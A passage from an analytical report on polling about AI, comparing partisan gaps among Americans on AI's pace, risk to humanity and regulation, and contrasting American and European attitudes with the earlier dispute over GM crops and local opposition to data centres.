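The 22-point gap on pace in September 2026 is the largest in the table on a question about the technology itself rather than about government. Sampling error could account for only a small part of it. AP-NORC interviewed 1,066 Democrats and 669 Republicans, counting independents with the party they lean towards, and gives margins of error of 4.3 and 4.7 points. A simple random sample of 1,066 people would have a margin of 3.0 points, so the design effect for Democrats is

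(4.3 / 3.0)² ≈ 2.05

The same calculation gives 1.54 for Republicans. With a separate design effect for each party, the standard error of the gap is

√(2.05 × 0.76 × 0.24 / 1,066 + 1.54 × 0.54 × 0.46 / 669) ≈ 0.030

or 3 points. Doubling that gives a margin of 6, so the true gap was probably between 16 and 28 points.

Knowing that someone thinks AI is developing too fast still wouldn't help a stranger much in guessing their party. In a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the chance that such a person is a Democrat is 76 / (76 + 54), or 58%. The equivalent figures were 53% for GM food and 72% for climate change.

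Less than four months earlier, YouGov had found a gap of only 5 points. One possible reason for the difference is that Republicans changed their minds in between. In September, people at the leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Trump pushed back because he feared China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Republicans who took their cue from him would have become less likely to say AI was moving too fast.

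But the two polls also differed in wording and in how they recruited people. Small differences can matter: 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in a YouGov poll in early May, and 65% did on a similar question three weeks later. AP-NORC's results also include almost nobody who was unsure. That might explain the higher figure among Democrats, because 9% of YouGov's Democrats said neither that AI was moving too quickly nor that its pace was about right. It can't explain the lower figure among Republicans, because having fewer unsure people wouldn't reduce the share who say "too quickly".

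So there may well have been a real shift in September, but showing it would take a second AP-NORC or YouGov poll with the same question.

In both parties, most people who think AI is developing at the wrong pace think it is too fast. Only 8% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly, and 2% said so to Pew Research Center (2026) in February. Republicans who don't think AI is developing too fast are mostly content with the pace.

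Americans' views on how fast AI should be developed depend heavily on the options a pollster offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey and reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options, and 30% of adults chose stopping the development of powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% chose slowing it down.

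The two results are compatible, because many people who prefer a slowdown would presumably also support a pause if it were the only option. But a politician who read only the institute's poll would overestimate the number of voters whose first choice is a pause.

### Could AI threaten humanity?

Questions about the worst outcomes produce wildly different totals:

- In September 2026, 73% of adults told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.
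- In a Politico poll the same month, 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.
- In April 2025, 56% told the Massachusetts researchers that AI would threaten the future of humanity.
- In the YouGov poll of May and June 2026, 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Half disagreed.

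These results don't contradict each other. It is easier to be somewhat concerned about a disaster than to believe it is certain, and YouGov's statement, which comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, leaves no chance of avoiding it. Given these totals, it would be careless to say that "most Americans" either expect or dismiss an AI catastrophe.

The Massachusetts poll is the most useful of the four for judging partisanship, because its question was about the danger itself. In that poll, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans saw a threat, a 7-point gap that would be within the margin of error in a poll of 900 people. Someone who saw a threat had about a 53% chance of being a Democrat. In 2018, fear of GM food was an equally weak sign of being a Republican.

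The poll is from April 2025, before the public warnings of September 2026. It is good evidence that the danger wasn't a partisan issue then, but much weaker evidence about today.

Large totals can limit how far apart the parties could be. In September, 86% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. About 46% of American adults are Republicans or lean that way, according to Pew. Suppose that every Democrat and independent supported the standards, so that the other 14% were all Republicans. Republican support would still be

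1 − 14 / 46 ≈ 70%

and the party gap would be 30 points. The true gap is almost certainly smaller, since some Democrats must have objected too. The same reasoning says far less about the 73% who were concerned about human survival, because it would allow a gap of almost 60 points.

AP-NORC's question on human control has a different weakness, because it concerns a goal that few people seem likely to oppose. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Even someone who thinks runaway AI is a fantasy could agree that this is important. The result shows that neither party is hostile to the goal, but not that they see the same danger.

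People who give the same answer about AI risk may fear different things. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. YouGov found that more Democrats called AI worse than people at thinking than called it equal or better, while Republicans were evenly divided (43% to 42%). Some Democrats may therefore worry about AI because they think it is bad at its job, rather than because they fear it will outsmart us.

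### Regulation and China

Democrats want more regulation of AI than Republicans do, but in most of these polls majorities of both parties want substantial regulation. The 22-point gap in Annenberg's poll is well outside the margin of error of about 7 points, but it is probably partly due to Democrats' general preference for regulation.

Eichen and colleagues concluded that the parties were "of one mind" on regulation despite the 12-point gap in their own poll. Party no longer had a significant effect once they controlled for race, education, sex, income, ideology and age. But ideology measures much of what makes someone a Democrat or a Republican. If conservatives oppose regulating AI and most conservatives are Republicans, a model that includes both ideology and party will attribute most of the gap to ideology, even though the parties are still 12 points apart.

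The party gap on the Fox News question in May 2026 was only 6 points, perhaps because Fox News asked what the rules should put first, not whether there should be rules. A Republican could therefore favour protecting the public without endorsing bigger government.

Republicans are thought to worry less about AI when competition with China is at stake. According to Goddard's summary of the Politico poll, Trump's voters are especially likely to want to keep a lead over other countries. AP-NORC found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think competing with countries like China should be a high priority, while Democrats were more likely to care about environmental harm.

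But when pollsters made people choose between caution and staying ahead, Republicans didn't reliably choose staying ahead. In the Napolitan poll, 48% of Republicans said light regulation was the bigger risk. That was slightly higher than the share of Democrats, though the difference is small enough to be chance. In late 2025, Fox News reported that 8 in 10 voters favoured developing AI carefully, while 2 in 10 favoured moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities in every group it looked at favoured caution.

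The parties did split in May over whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act on its own. About 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate, and about 6 in 10 Republicans didn't. The parties have disagreed about international cooperation for decades, so the split over AI may reflect that older disagreement. Even if both parties feared AI equally, the split would matter a great deal to anyone hoping to negotiate an AI treaty.

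### AI companies and the two parties

Views of AI companies have changed faster than views of the danger. In Axios's yearly Harris poll on the reputations of well-known companies, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also widened.

These are points on a reputation score, so they aren't comparable with a difference between two percentages. But the change is more convincing than most comparisons between AI polls because the company and the poll are the same.

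Anthropic's gap was only 1 point. Earlier in 2026 the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards that stop the military from using its technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Republicans had simply warmed to AI in general, Anthropic should have benefited too. The small gap suggests that people were judging companies partly by their relationship with Trump, but Anthropic is only one company, and many Americans presumably know very little about it.

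Opinions of AI in general have also become somewhat partisan. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* that in April 2026, 61% of Democrats viewed AI unfavourably, while 53% of Republicans viewed it favourably. At most 47% of Republicans can have viewed it unfavourably, so the parties differed by at least 14 points on that measure.

Neither party owns AI as an issue yet, because neither has a reputation for handling it well. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half the people in each party thought their own party was better on AI.

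An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March 2026 found similar results, according to The Washington Times (2026) and The Greek Courier (2026). About a fifth of voters trusted Republicans on AI, and about a fifth trusted Democrats, the lowest shares for any issue in the poll. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster who worked on the poll, called AI "up for grabs".

Other pollsters have found a Democratic lead. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a significant advantage for the party in September. In April, Fox News found Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, which is within the margin of error. Those figures total 97%, so hardly anyone in the Fox poll said "neither", and 84% of Republicans picked their own party. When people have to choose a party, most partisans choose their own, even if they have a low opinion of both parties on the issue.

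Naming politicians makes the answers even more partisan. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump at regulating AI, and 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was almost the same as the 66-point gap on lowering drug prices, so people were mostly saying which politician they liked.

### Why different polls don't make a trend

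These polls used different questions, so comparing their party gaps can give a misleading trend. Pew's gap of +1 in June 2025, YouGov's +5 a year later and AP-NORC's +22 that September would suggest that AI was rapidly becoming partisan. The parties would seem to be moving closer together if the comparison were instead between Annenberg's +24 on regulation in early 2026 and Fox's +6 in May.

If *G* is the gap a pollster measures, *T* is the true gap in how worried the parties are, and *W* is whatever the wording adds or removes, then for any two polls

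*G*₂ − *G*₁ = (*T*₂ − *T*₁) + (*W*₂ − *W*₁) + sampling error

When comparing two polls, the effect of question wording cancels out only if both ask the same question. Otherwise, it can be as large as the change over time being measured. In summer 2026, the partisan gap among the same Annenberg respondents was 5 points on AI's impact and 22 points on regulation, even though both were measured at the same time.

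Even when the question is identical, the gap between parties can depend on how a pollster sorts people into them. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center first published its spring results, 47% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, a gap of 12 points. When it republished those results with the summer ones, it sorted people slightly differently, and the spring gap became 7 points. The summer gap was 5 points, so comparing it with the first spring report would wrongly suggest that the gap had more than halved.

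With the same sorting in both rounds, Annenberg's two surveys show very little change:

| Answer | Party gap, February–March 2026 | Party gap, June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | +7 | +5 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | +24 | +22 |

The differences between the two rounds are well within sampling error. But four months is a short time, and the second round ended before the September warnings.

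In polls that repeated the same questions and reported answers by party, Democrats caught up with Republicans in everyday concern about AI between 2023 and 2025, and views of OpenAI became more partisan between 2024 and 2026. These polls don't cover the belief that AI threatens humanity, the belief that matters most for judging whether AI risk has become identity-coded.

### Does the gap grow with attention?

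On climate change, well-informed Democrats and Republicans disagree more than uninformed ones. The published polls on AI give little evidence of whether the same is true of AI. Annenberg's tables, for example, break down answers by party, by age and by how much people use AI, but they don't divide Democrats and Republicans by how much they have heard about it.

Its surveys are also too small. The party gap among the more attentive half of respondents would have to differ from the gap among the less attentive half by about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance. With AP-NORC's larger sample, the difference would still have to be about 13 points. Pew's panel is more promising because several thousand people answer each survey.

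Changes over time give some indirect evidence against the idea that simply hearing more about AI polarises people. The share of Americans who told Pew that they had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 47% in June 2025, while the gap in concern between the parties shrank from 13 points to almost nothing. The gap could still have widened among the most attentive people, since party averages could hide changes in their views.

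It is also unclear whether party matters more among graduates than among everyone else. Eichen and colleagues only held education constant in their model, which shows whether party matters, on average, among people with the same education. Testing for a difference between graduates and everyone else would require an extra term, like the *L* × *s* in Kahan's equation for climate change.

Americans seem to have firmer opinions about AI than they had about GM food. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. Their answers about AI's impact on the country were about as consistent between the two rounds (a correlation of 0.64) as their reports of how often they used AI (0.66). Kahan could explain the missing party gap on GM food by saying that people were making up their answers, but that explanation works less well for AI.

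### Do voters follow their leaders?

The timing of the shift in answers to Pew's question partly fits the theory that voters take cues from politicians. Republican concern fell by 9 points between the 2023 and 2025 surveys. Between those surveys, Trump returned to office and his administration was openly enthusiastic about AI.

Democrats fit the theory less well. Their concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, before the parties' leaders had taken clearly different positions. It then rose only 5 more points. ChatGPT came out between the 2021 and 2023 polls, and Democrats may just have been reacting to it. The party figures are also two years apart, so it is impossible to tell whether Republicans became less concerned before or after Trump's return.

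Another explanation has little to do with AI. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, and the government is responsible for controlling AI. Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats under Biden, but Democrats had caught up within months of Trump taking office. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats (54%) trusted the European Union to do so.

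If people are reacting to whoever is president, the gap should reverse again when a Democrat wins the White House. A gap that persisted would look more like the one on climate change, where Democrats have been the more worried party under presidents of both parties. The first few polls after the next change of president would therefore be better evidence of whether AI has become identity-coded than a dozen more taken under Trump.

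Trump doesn't seem to have persuaded most people of his own view, either. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI in September, and 54% of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast. That second share should be much lower if Republicans followed him as closely on AI as Barber and Pope's most loyal participants did on other issues, although his signals on AI had been mixed.

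### Party compared with age, sex and AI use

Party isn't always the best predictor of what an American thinks about AI. The next table uses Annenberg's summer 2026 survey to compare gaps by party, age and AI use in the share of people giving each answer. The age gap is the share among people under 30 minus the share among those 65 or over. The use gap is the share among people who hadn't used AI in the past month minus the share among heavy users.

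| Answer | Party gap | Age gap | Use gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | +5 | +17 | +25 |
| Negative for jobs | +16 | +19 | +1 |
| Negative for the accuracy of online news | +12 | +20 | +8 |
| Negative for children's safety online | +9 | +9 | +11 |
| Negative for privacy | +9 | +8 | −1 |
| Negative for the environment | +21 | +32 | +8 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | +22 | +4 | +8 |

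The margins of error are about 7 points for party, 10 for use and 11 for age, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Comparing the youngest adults with the oldest also makes age look slightly more important relative to party, because it leaves out everyone in between, while the two parties cover most of the sample.

Age and AI use predict whether someone expects AI to be bad for the country much better than party does, but party is a much better predictor of whether they want more regulation. This is roughly what we would expect if Americans based their views of AI on their own lives and their views of regulation on their politics.

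Using AI probably makes people somewhat less afraid of it, but the link between use and fear doesn't prove this, because people who dislike AI probably also avoid it to some extent. The use gap was only 12 points in the spring survey, when fewer people said they hadn't used AI, so 25 points may be too high. Democrats and Republicans used AI about equally often in summer 2026, so differences in use can't explain the party gaps.

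Young people's pessimism doesn't reliably make them more cautious. In AP-NORC's poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than people aged 60 or over. But Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* found that voters aged 65 or over were more likely than those under 30 to say AI was moving too quickly. In the Fox poll of May 2026, 88% of voters aged 65 or over wanted rules to put protecting the public first, compared with 66% of those under 30. That 22-point gap was much larger than the 6-point gap between the parties, and it was in the opposite direction to the age gaps in Annenberg's table.

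Polls of about 1,000 voters include few people under 30, so some of this disagreement may be noise. Younger adults may also expect more harm from AI but have less faith that rules would prevent it. Either way, age wouldn't predict whether someone supports slowing AI.

Women tend to be warier of AI than men, and more of them are Democrats, which raises the possibility that part of the party gap is really a gap between the sexes. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), women made up 64% of the Democrats and 47% of the Republicans. Even if women everywhere were 20 points more likely than men to say that AI was developing too fast, that difference in make-up would create a party gap of only

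(0.64 − 0.47) × 20 ≈ 3 points

which leaves most of the 22 points in AP-NORC's September poll unexplained.

Party predicts answers to many of these questions less strongly than age does, but more consistently. In Annenberg's two 2026 surveys, Democrats were more pessimistic than Republicans about all 13 areas of life covered. The gaps ranged from 4 points for medical research to 21 for the environment, and few were large. Still, a voter who hears about AI mainly through arguments over jobs, electricity and the environment could come to see worrying about AI as something Democrats do, even if Republicans are nearly as likely to fear that AI threatens humanity.

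## Whether AI divides Americans and Europeans as genetically modified crops did

Americans are more worried about AI than most Europeans are, the reverse of the pattern on GM food in the late 1990s. But Italians and Greeks are about as worried as Americans, and the British fall between Americans and most other Europeans.

### Who worries more

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) compares answers from 25 countries to Pew Research Center's question about AI in daily life. Pew interviewed 28,333 people outside the United States between January and April 2025, and Americans in March and June. The table's last three columns give the share of people with at least some trust in each government, or in the EU, to regulate AI effectively.

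| Country | More concerned than excited | Trust own country | Trust the EU | Trust the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 44% | 43% | 44% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 42% | 32% |
| Greece | 47% | 22% | 38% | 37% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 57% | 56% | 37% |
| Spain | 39% | 55% | 61% | 34% |
| Poland | 37% | 53% | 44% | 37% |
| France | 35% | 47% | 47% | 21% |
| Netherlands | 34% | 68% | 68% | 35% |
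| Hungary | 33% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Sweden | 31% | 55% | 54% | 25% |
| Germany | 29% | 70% | 71% | 33% |

Median concern among the nine EU countries is 35%, 15 points below the American level. Pew interviewed an average of about 1,200 people in each country. With a design effect of 1.5, chance could produce a difference of about 4 points between the United States and any other country, so Americans were clearly more worried than the British but not clearly more than the Greeks.

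Survey method probably isn't the main reason Americans were more concerned about AI than Europeans. Pew interviewed Europeans by phone and most Americans online, and people may give gloomier answers online. But Pew also phoned Canadians, and 45% of them were mainly concerned.

The gap between Americans and Europeans is widest among young adults. Among people under 35, 47% of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 31% in Britain, 25% in France and 20% in Germany. Among people aged 50 and over, the figures were 54%, 46%, 42% and 35%. Older Greeks and Italians were slightly more likely than older Americans to be mainly concerned, but only 18% of young Greeks were.

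Other surveys find that English-speaking countries in general, and not just the United States, are more negative about AI. YouGov found this when it compared them with Western European countries in a nine-country study (*English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*). In a 32-country Ipsos survey from 2026, Americans were the most likely to think AI would make their country's economy worse (*Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*). Canadians, Australians and the British were also unusually nervous. Products that use AI made 62% of Britons nervous, compared with an average of 50% across the 32 countries (Ipsos' *The British reserve*). When Ipsos asked about banning AI in schools, the five most sceptical countries were Canada, Ireland, the United States, Australia and Britain (Ipsos' *Can Reform rebound?*).

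The pollster Mandate found much the same thing in a 2026 survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know.

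These questions cover daily life, products, schools and society, but not loss of control. It would take a separate international survey to find out whether Americans also fear loss of control more than Europeans do.

National attitudes to GM food don't seem to have carried over to AI either. Across the eight European countries in both the 1999 Eurobarometer and Pew's survey, the correlation between opposition to GM food in 1999 and concern about AI in 2025 is only 0.28. Without Greece, which is near the top of both lists, it is −0.07. People in France and Sweden were among the most hostile to GM food and are now fairly relaxed about AI, while Italians were average on GM food and are the most worried about AI. Eight countries are too few to rule out a weak link, but the correlation should be much higher if a lasting national suspicion of new technology explained both attitudes.

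### Trust in regulators

Trust in government may explain some of the difference between countries. Across the 11 countries in the table, the correlation between trusting one's own country to regulate AI and being mainly concerned about AI is −0.78. Germans and the Dutch trust their governments more and worry less than Greeks and Italians do. Within 19 of the 25 countries, too, people who were mainly excited about AI had more trust in their own government to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned.

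But Canada and Australia don't fit this pattern. About 65% of people in each country trusted their government on AI, almost as many as in the Netherlands, yet they were nearly as worried as Americans. Optimism about AI could also cause trust, rather than result from it.

Europeans have little trust in the United States to regulate AI. Only 21% of the French and 33% of Germans trusted it to do so, and Hungary was the only European country in the survey where more than half did. This distrust hasn't made them especially afraid of AI. The French and the Swedes, who trusted the United States least, were much less worried about AI than Americans were.

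A public that is calmer about AI can still want it regulated. In YouGov's *European Political Monthly*, a 2025 survey of seven EU countries, between 55% and 73% of people in each country said that effective regulation mattered more than encouraging development. Their leaders had just used a summit in Paris to promote lighter rules and more investment. Americans want more regulation too. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 65% of them thought in early 2026 that the government had done too little.

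European governments eventually gave way to voters who opposed GM crops, while American governments never had to. Voters on both sides of the Atlantic want rules for AI, so if the United States and the European Union end up with very different laws, it will be hard to attribute the difference to public opinion.

### Parties in Britain, Germany and France

Pew's party comparisons for Europe are about trust in regulators, so they don't show whether worry about AI follows party. In Germany, 43% of people who liked the far-right Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of people who disliked the party. The figures were 46% and 63% for Reform UK, and 38% and 52% for France's National Rally. In all three countries, supporters of these parties were more likely than other people to trust the United States.

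These are opinions about the EU and the United States, not about AI. Poushter and colleagues found that people who like the EU or the United States in general also trust it on AI. Someone who votes for the Alternative for Germany would probably distrust the EU to regulate other things too, such as fishing.

In Mandate's survey, which asked about AI itself, as many as 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain saw AI as harmful, while comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain were mostly positive or neutral. Social Europe concludes that hostility to AI on the left is "a distinctly Anglo-American" product. That conclusion may be too strong, because the examples leave out Germany and France. Even the 57% is only 7 points above the figure for all Americans and 11 points above the figure for all Britons, so progressives in the two countries differ little from the public as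 a whole.

In Britain, the left is also divided over AI. Supporters of Labour, the governing party, use AI assistants more than other parties' supporters do, according to City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*. Green voters are much more hostile, at least to data centres. Morgan McSweeney, a former chief of staff in Downing Street, has tried to take AI out of left–right politics by calling it a contest of "democrats against authoritarians" in which democrats must learn to use AI.

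*The UK AI Compass*, a 2026 study of 2,911 British adults, found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. With that much agreement, few British politicians would gain from opposing such laws outright. *UK Compass*, the same project's report, tested several arguments for regulation and found that only the promise to rein in the power of tech billionaires appealed to both Green and Reform voters. Even a majority of Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business argument.

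The report expresses more concern about medical records. Only seven points separated supporters and opponents of letting the health service share patient data with tech companies. Labour's remaining voters tended to support sharing, while the voters it had lost tended to oppose it, and more strongly. The report warns that data sharing could become a "binary cultural identity question". If it did, Britain might have an identity-coded dispute about AI that was unrelated to AI escaping control.

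The pollster Focaldata seems to expect a wider division. In October 2026 it published an article on British polling, *AI as the next political divide*, in Sam Freedman's newsletter. The figures above show no clear divide yet.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, noted that AI had not become strongly polarising in advanced democracies and ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why. They concluded that politicising AI makes it less useful for mobilising voters. If they are right, party leaders have a reason to leave the subject alone, much as American leaders left GM food alone. But they collected their data in late 2024, before AI had featured much in any national election.

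### Trigger events, benefits and distrust

European opinion turned against GM food within about three years, after mad cow disease, unlabelled soybeans and a cloned sheep. The nearest equivalent for AI so far is probably the release of ChatGPT, which reached people on both continents at the same time in late 2022. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Ipsos surveys to show that the share of Europeans who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025, by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain. The American and European figures come from different questions, so they can't be used to measure how far the continents moved apart. But surveys that asked the same kind of question about GM food in the late 1990s found support collapsing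 across most of Europe, and there had been no similar collapse in support for AI by 2025.

It still could. Many continental Europeans are undecided about AI, and people without a settled view are presumably easier to frighten.

Social Europe reports that the historian Timothy Garton Ash thought even an AI disaster on the scale of Hiroshima probably wouldn't push humanity to protect itself. The GM case suggests that public opinion, at least, can shift after much less, as it did after the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which harmed nobody. But Garton Ash was thinking of agreements between rival powers, which are much harder to get than a change in public opinion.

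People can see what they get from AI, a strong protection that GM food lacked. In Mandate's survey, 65% of Spaniards, 47% of Americans and 37% of Britons used an AI chatbot every week. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week. Ipsos found that AI had saved time at work for 49% of American workers, and for an average of 62% of workers across the 32 countries it surveyed.

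In this respect AI looks more like GM medicines, which most Europeans accepted, than like GM food. The mixed feelings about AI in the English-speaking countries show signs of this. King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026) found that 41% of people in Britain were afraid of AI and 48% would rather avoid it, but more people expected to use it in future (43%) than didn't (26%). Some of them may feel they have little choice, because an office worker usually can't choose the company's software the way a shopper could avoid GM food by buying a different product.

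Medical benefits may be particularly persuasive. *The Centre Cannot Hold* (Weir and Cridland, 2026), written for ThinkLabour, reports an experiment in which different groups of Britons saw made-up headlines about either AI in the National Health Service or driverless taxis. The health service headlines changed opinions more. One of them was about AI taking over hospital jobs, so the effect can presumably work in either direction.

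Useful products protect the companies that sell them better than they protect the whole industry. Someone who would miss a chatbot might still be happy for companies to stop training more powerful models, because today's chatbots would remain available.

People distrust AI companies as much as they distrusted Monsanto, but Americans and Europeans now share that distrust. Most American voters don't trust AI company leaders to act in society's interests, according to *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026). Three in five Britons dislike the big AI firms, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026). In the 1990s, Europeans could treat GM food as something foreign companies were pushing on them. Most of the big AI companies are also American, but that doesn't seem to make Americans like them any more.

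### Rivalry and expert warnings

Many Americans worry about falling behind in AI, whereas no government in the 1990s believed that falling behind in GM maize would leave it defenceless. Most people in the Politico poll that Goddard summarised thought AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were divided on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps lose the lead to reduce that risk. Few if any people who feared GM food seem to have also wanted their country to grow more of it than rival countries did.

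The rivalry probably also restrains European governments, which are behind and fear that strict rules would leave them further behind. That was the thinking at the Paris summit. By contrast, a European country that banned a GM crop gave up very little, because its farmers could keep growing and selling the old varieties.

Experts' warnings, which were mostly missing from the dispute over GM food, should push in the opposite direction. In Pew's survey in early 2025, the French (52%) and Germans (51%) were slightly more likely than Americans (47%) to have heard a lot about AI, but far less worried about it. In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were also more likely to be excited about it. This suggests that the warnings had not yet shaped public opinion, since one might otherwise expect the best-informed countries to be the most worried. But people may have heard mostly about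 chatbots, and the survey was more than a year before the public warnings of September 2026.

### Data centres as the weak point

European campaigners beat GM food by pressuring supermarkets. AI companies don't sell through anything like a supermarket, but they do need huge data centres, which require land, electricity and usually a local authority's permission.

In Annenberg's survey of early 2026, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) cites an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which about two-thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed them in their own communities. In the same poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good.

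In Britain, ThinkLabour and colleagues found 39% against a local data centre and 20% in favour. Ipsos' *Over half of Britons oppose new data centres in their local area* (2026), published the same autumn, found 53% against and 16% in favour. The wording may partly explain the difference. ThinkLabour, a group close to the Labour Party, told people that data centres run things like websites and streaming as well as AI, which makes them sound fairly harmless.

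Much of the difference disappears if we leave out everyone who was neutral or unsure. The share of the remaining people who were opposed is

49 / (49 + 21) = 70%

in the American survey, and 66% and 77% in the two British ones. So the British are about as hostile to a local data centre as Americans are, although far fewer of them have seen one. The United States has nine times as many. On the continent people seem to mind less. In Mandate's survey, 63% of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, and the European figures were between a third and a half of that.

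American opposition crosses party lines. About 46% of adults are Republicans or lean that way, so even if every other American opposed new data centres, the two-thirds in the October poll would have to include at least

(67 − 54) / 46 ≈ 28%

of Republicans. The true share must be higher, because some Democrats support them. Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, wrote of the parties' "shared hatred" of data centres, and November's local and state ballot results were hard to mistake.

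Members of Congress are much more divided on data centres than voters are, but the subject seems to matter more to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. ThinkLabour and colleagues cite research by the consultancy Milltown Partners, which found that Democratic voters reward a candidate for opposing data centres four times as much as Republican voters do. They also cite an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. That figure is probably too high, since people readily agree that something mattered when a pollster brings it up. Voters in both parties dislike data centres, but opposing them could become a Democratic cause if Democrats keep campaigning on the subject and Republicans keep defending the industry.

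British opinion already divides somewhat by party, although not along the usual lines. Labour voters were the most supportive of a local data centre, at 27%, while 56% of Green voters were opposed, 41% strongly. A Labour government that wants to build more data centres therefore risks losing voters to its left.

Data centres are easier to put pressure on than supermarkets in one respect, because residents can stop a building directly, without persuading a company that it will lose customers. In most other ways they are worse targets. When the supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, processors had nowhere else in Europe to sell them, but a company that one county turns away can build in another county or country. Refusals would slow the industry only if they were common enough to cause a shortage of sites.

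Residents' reasons for opposing data centres also matter. Ipsos found that Britons were anxious about energy bills, their communities and the environment. When ThinkLabour asked what would make a data centre more acceptable, 35% chose local jobs and 33% lower bills, while only 26% said that nothing on the list would. An AI company may be able to win over many opponents with cheaper electricity without limiting what it trains there, whereas no seed company could have paid people to accept food they thought was poisonous.

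### Two earlier comparisons with GM crops

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Genetically Modified Organisms* treats the transatlantic dispute over GM crops as a "precautionary tale" for governing AI. The phrase is a play on the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to restrict something before it has been proved harmful. The paper opens by describing GM organisms in terms that could easily describe AI, as a long-awaited technology that promised to extend life, transform production and reduce poverty, and that came mostly from American companies with the help of federal research money.

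As with GM crops, the companies developing AI are mostly American, and expectations of the technology are at least as grand. But a technology's origins turn out to be a poor guide to who will object to it. Americans were relaxed about GM crops and Europeans were alarmed, but by 2025 neither description fit their views of AI. Governments could still clash over AI, and Europeans' low trust in the United States as a regulator could make such a dispute worse.

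The other comparison, a 2023 study, examined whether GM protests showed that protesters could win a US-led pause in AI development within about five years. It drew on 70 to 80 hours of reading about GM crops and a survey of six historians. Its author, who disclosed having taken part in AI protests, was less confident about the lessons for AI than about the history.

It found several reasons for hope. The public was already worried about AI. Small protests had worked before. Activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's offices and got plenty of coverage without a mass movement behind them. And the biotechnology industry, which spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, was probably a stronger opponent than the AI industry was in 2023.

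The last of these is out of date, as the author warned could happen quickly. After their spending on the 2026 elections, AI companies are no longer beginners in politics, though campaign spending isn't the same as lobbying.

The study's main reason for pessimism was that AI protesters lacked political allies. The GM campaigners had Green parties in government, whereas in 2023 it was unclear whether any policymaker supported a pause. This has also changed. Sanders and Casar's bill would impose a pause, and dozens of senators now talk about catastrophic risk. But many of those who take the risk seriously don't want a pause. The study anticipated this, noting that a politician who expects very powerful AI soon may be especially afraid of China building it first.

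It was wrong, or at least too early, in saying that ChatGPT's release had not shifted public opinion much. By August 2023, Pew had recorded the largest rise in American concern about AI in any of its surveys on the question. Protests probably contributed little to the rise, since most Americans had a new product to react to and very few had met a protester.

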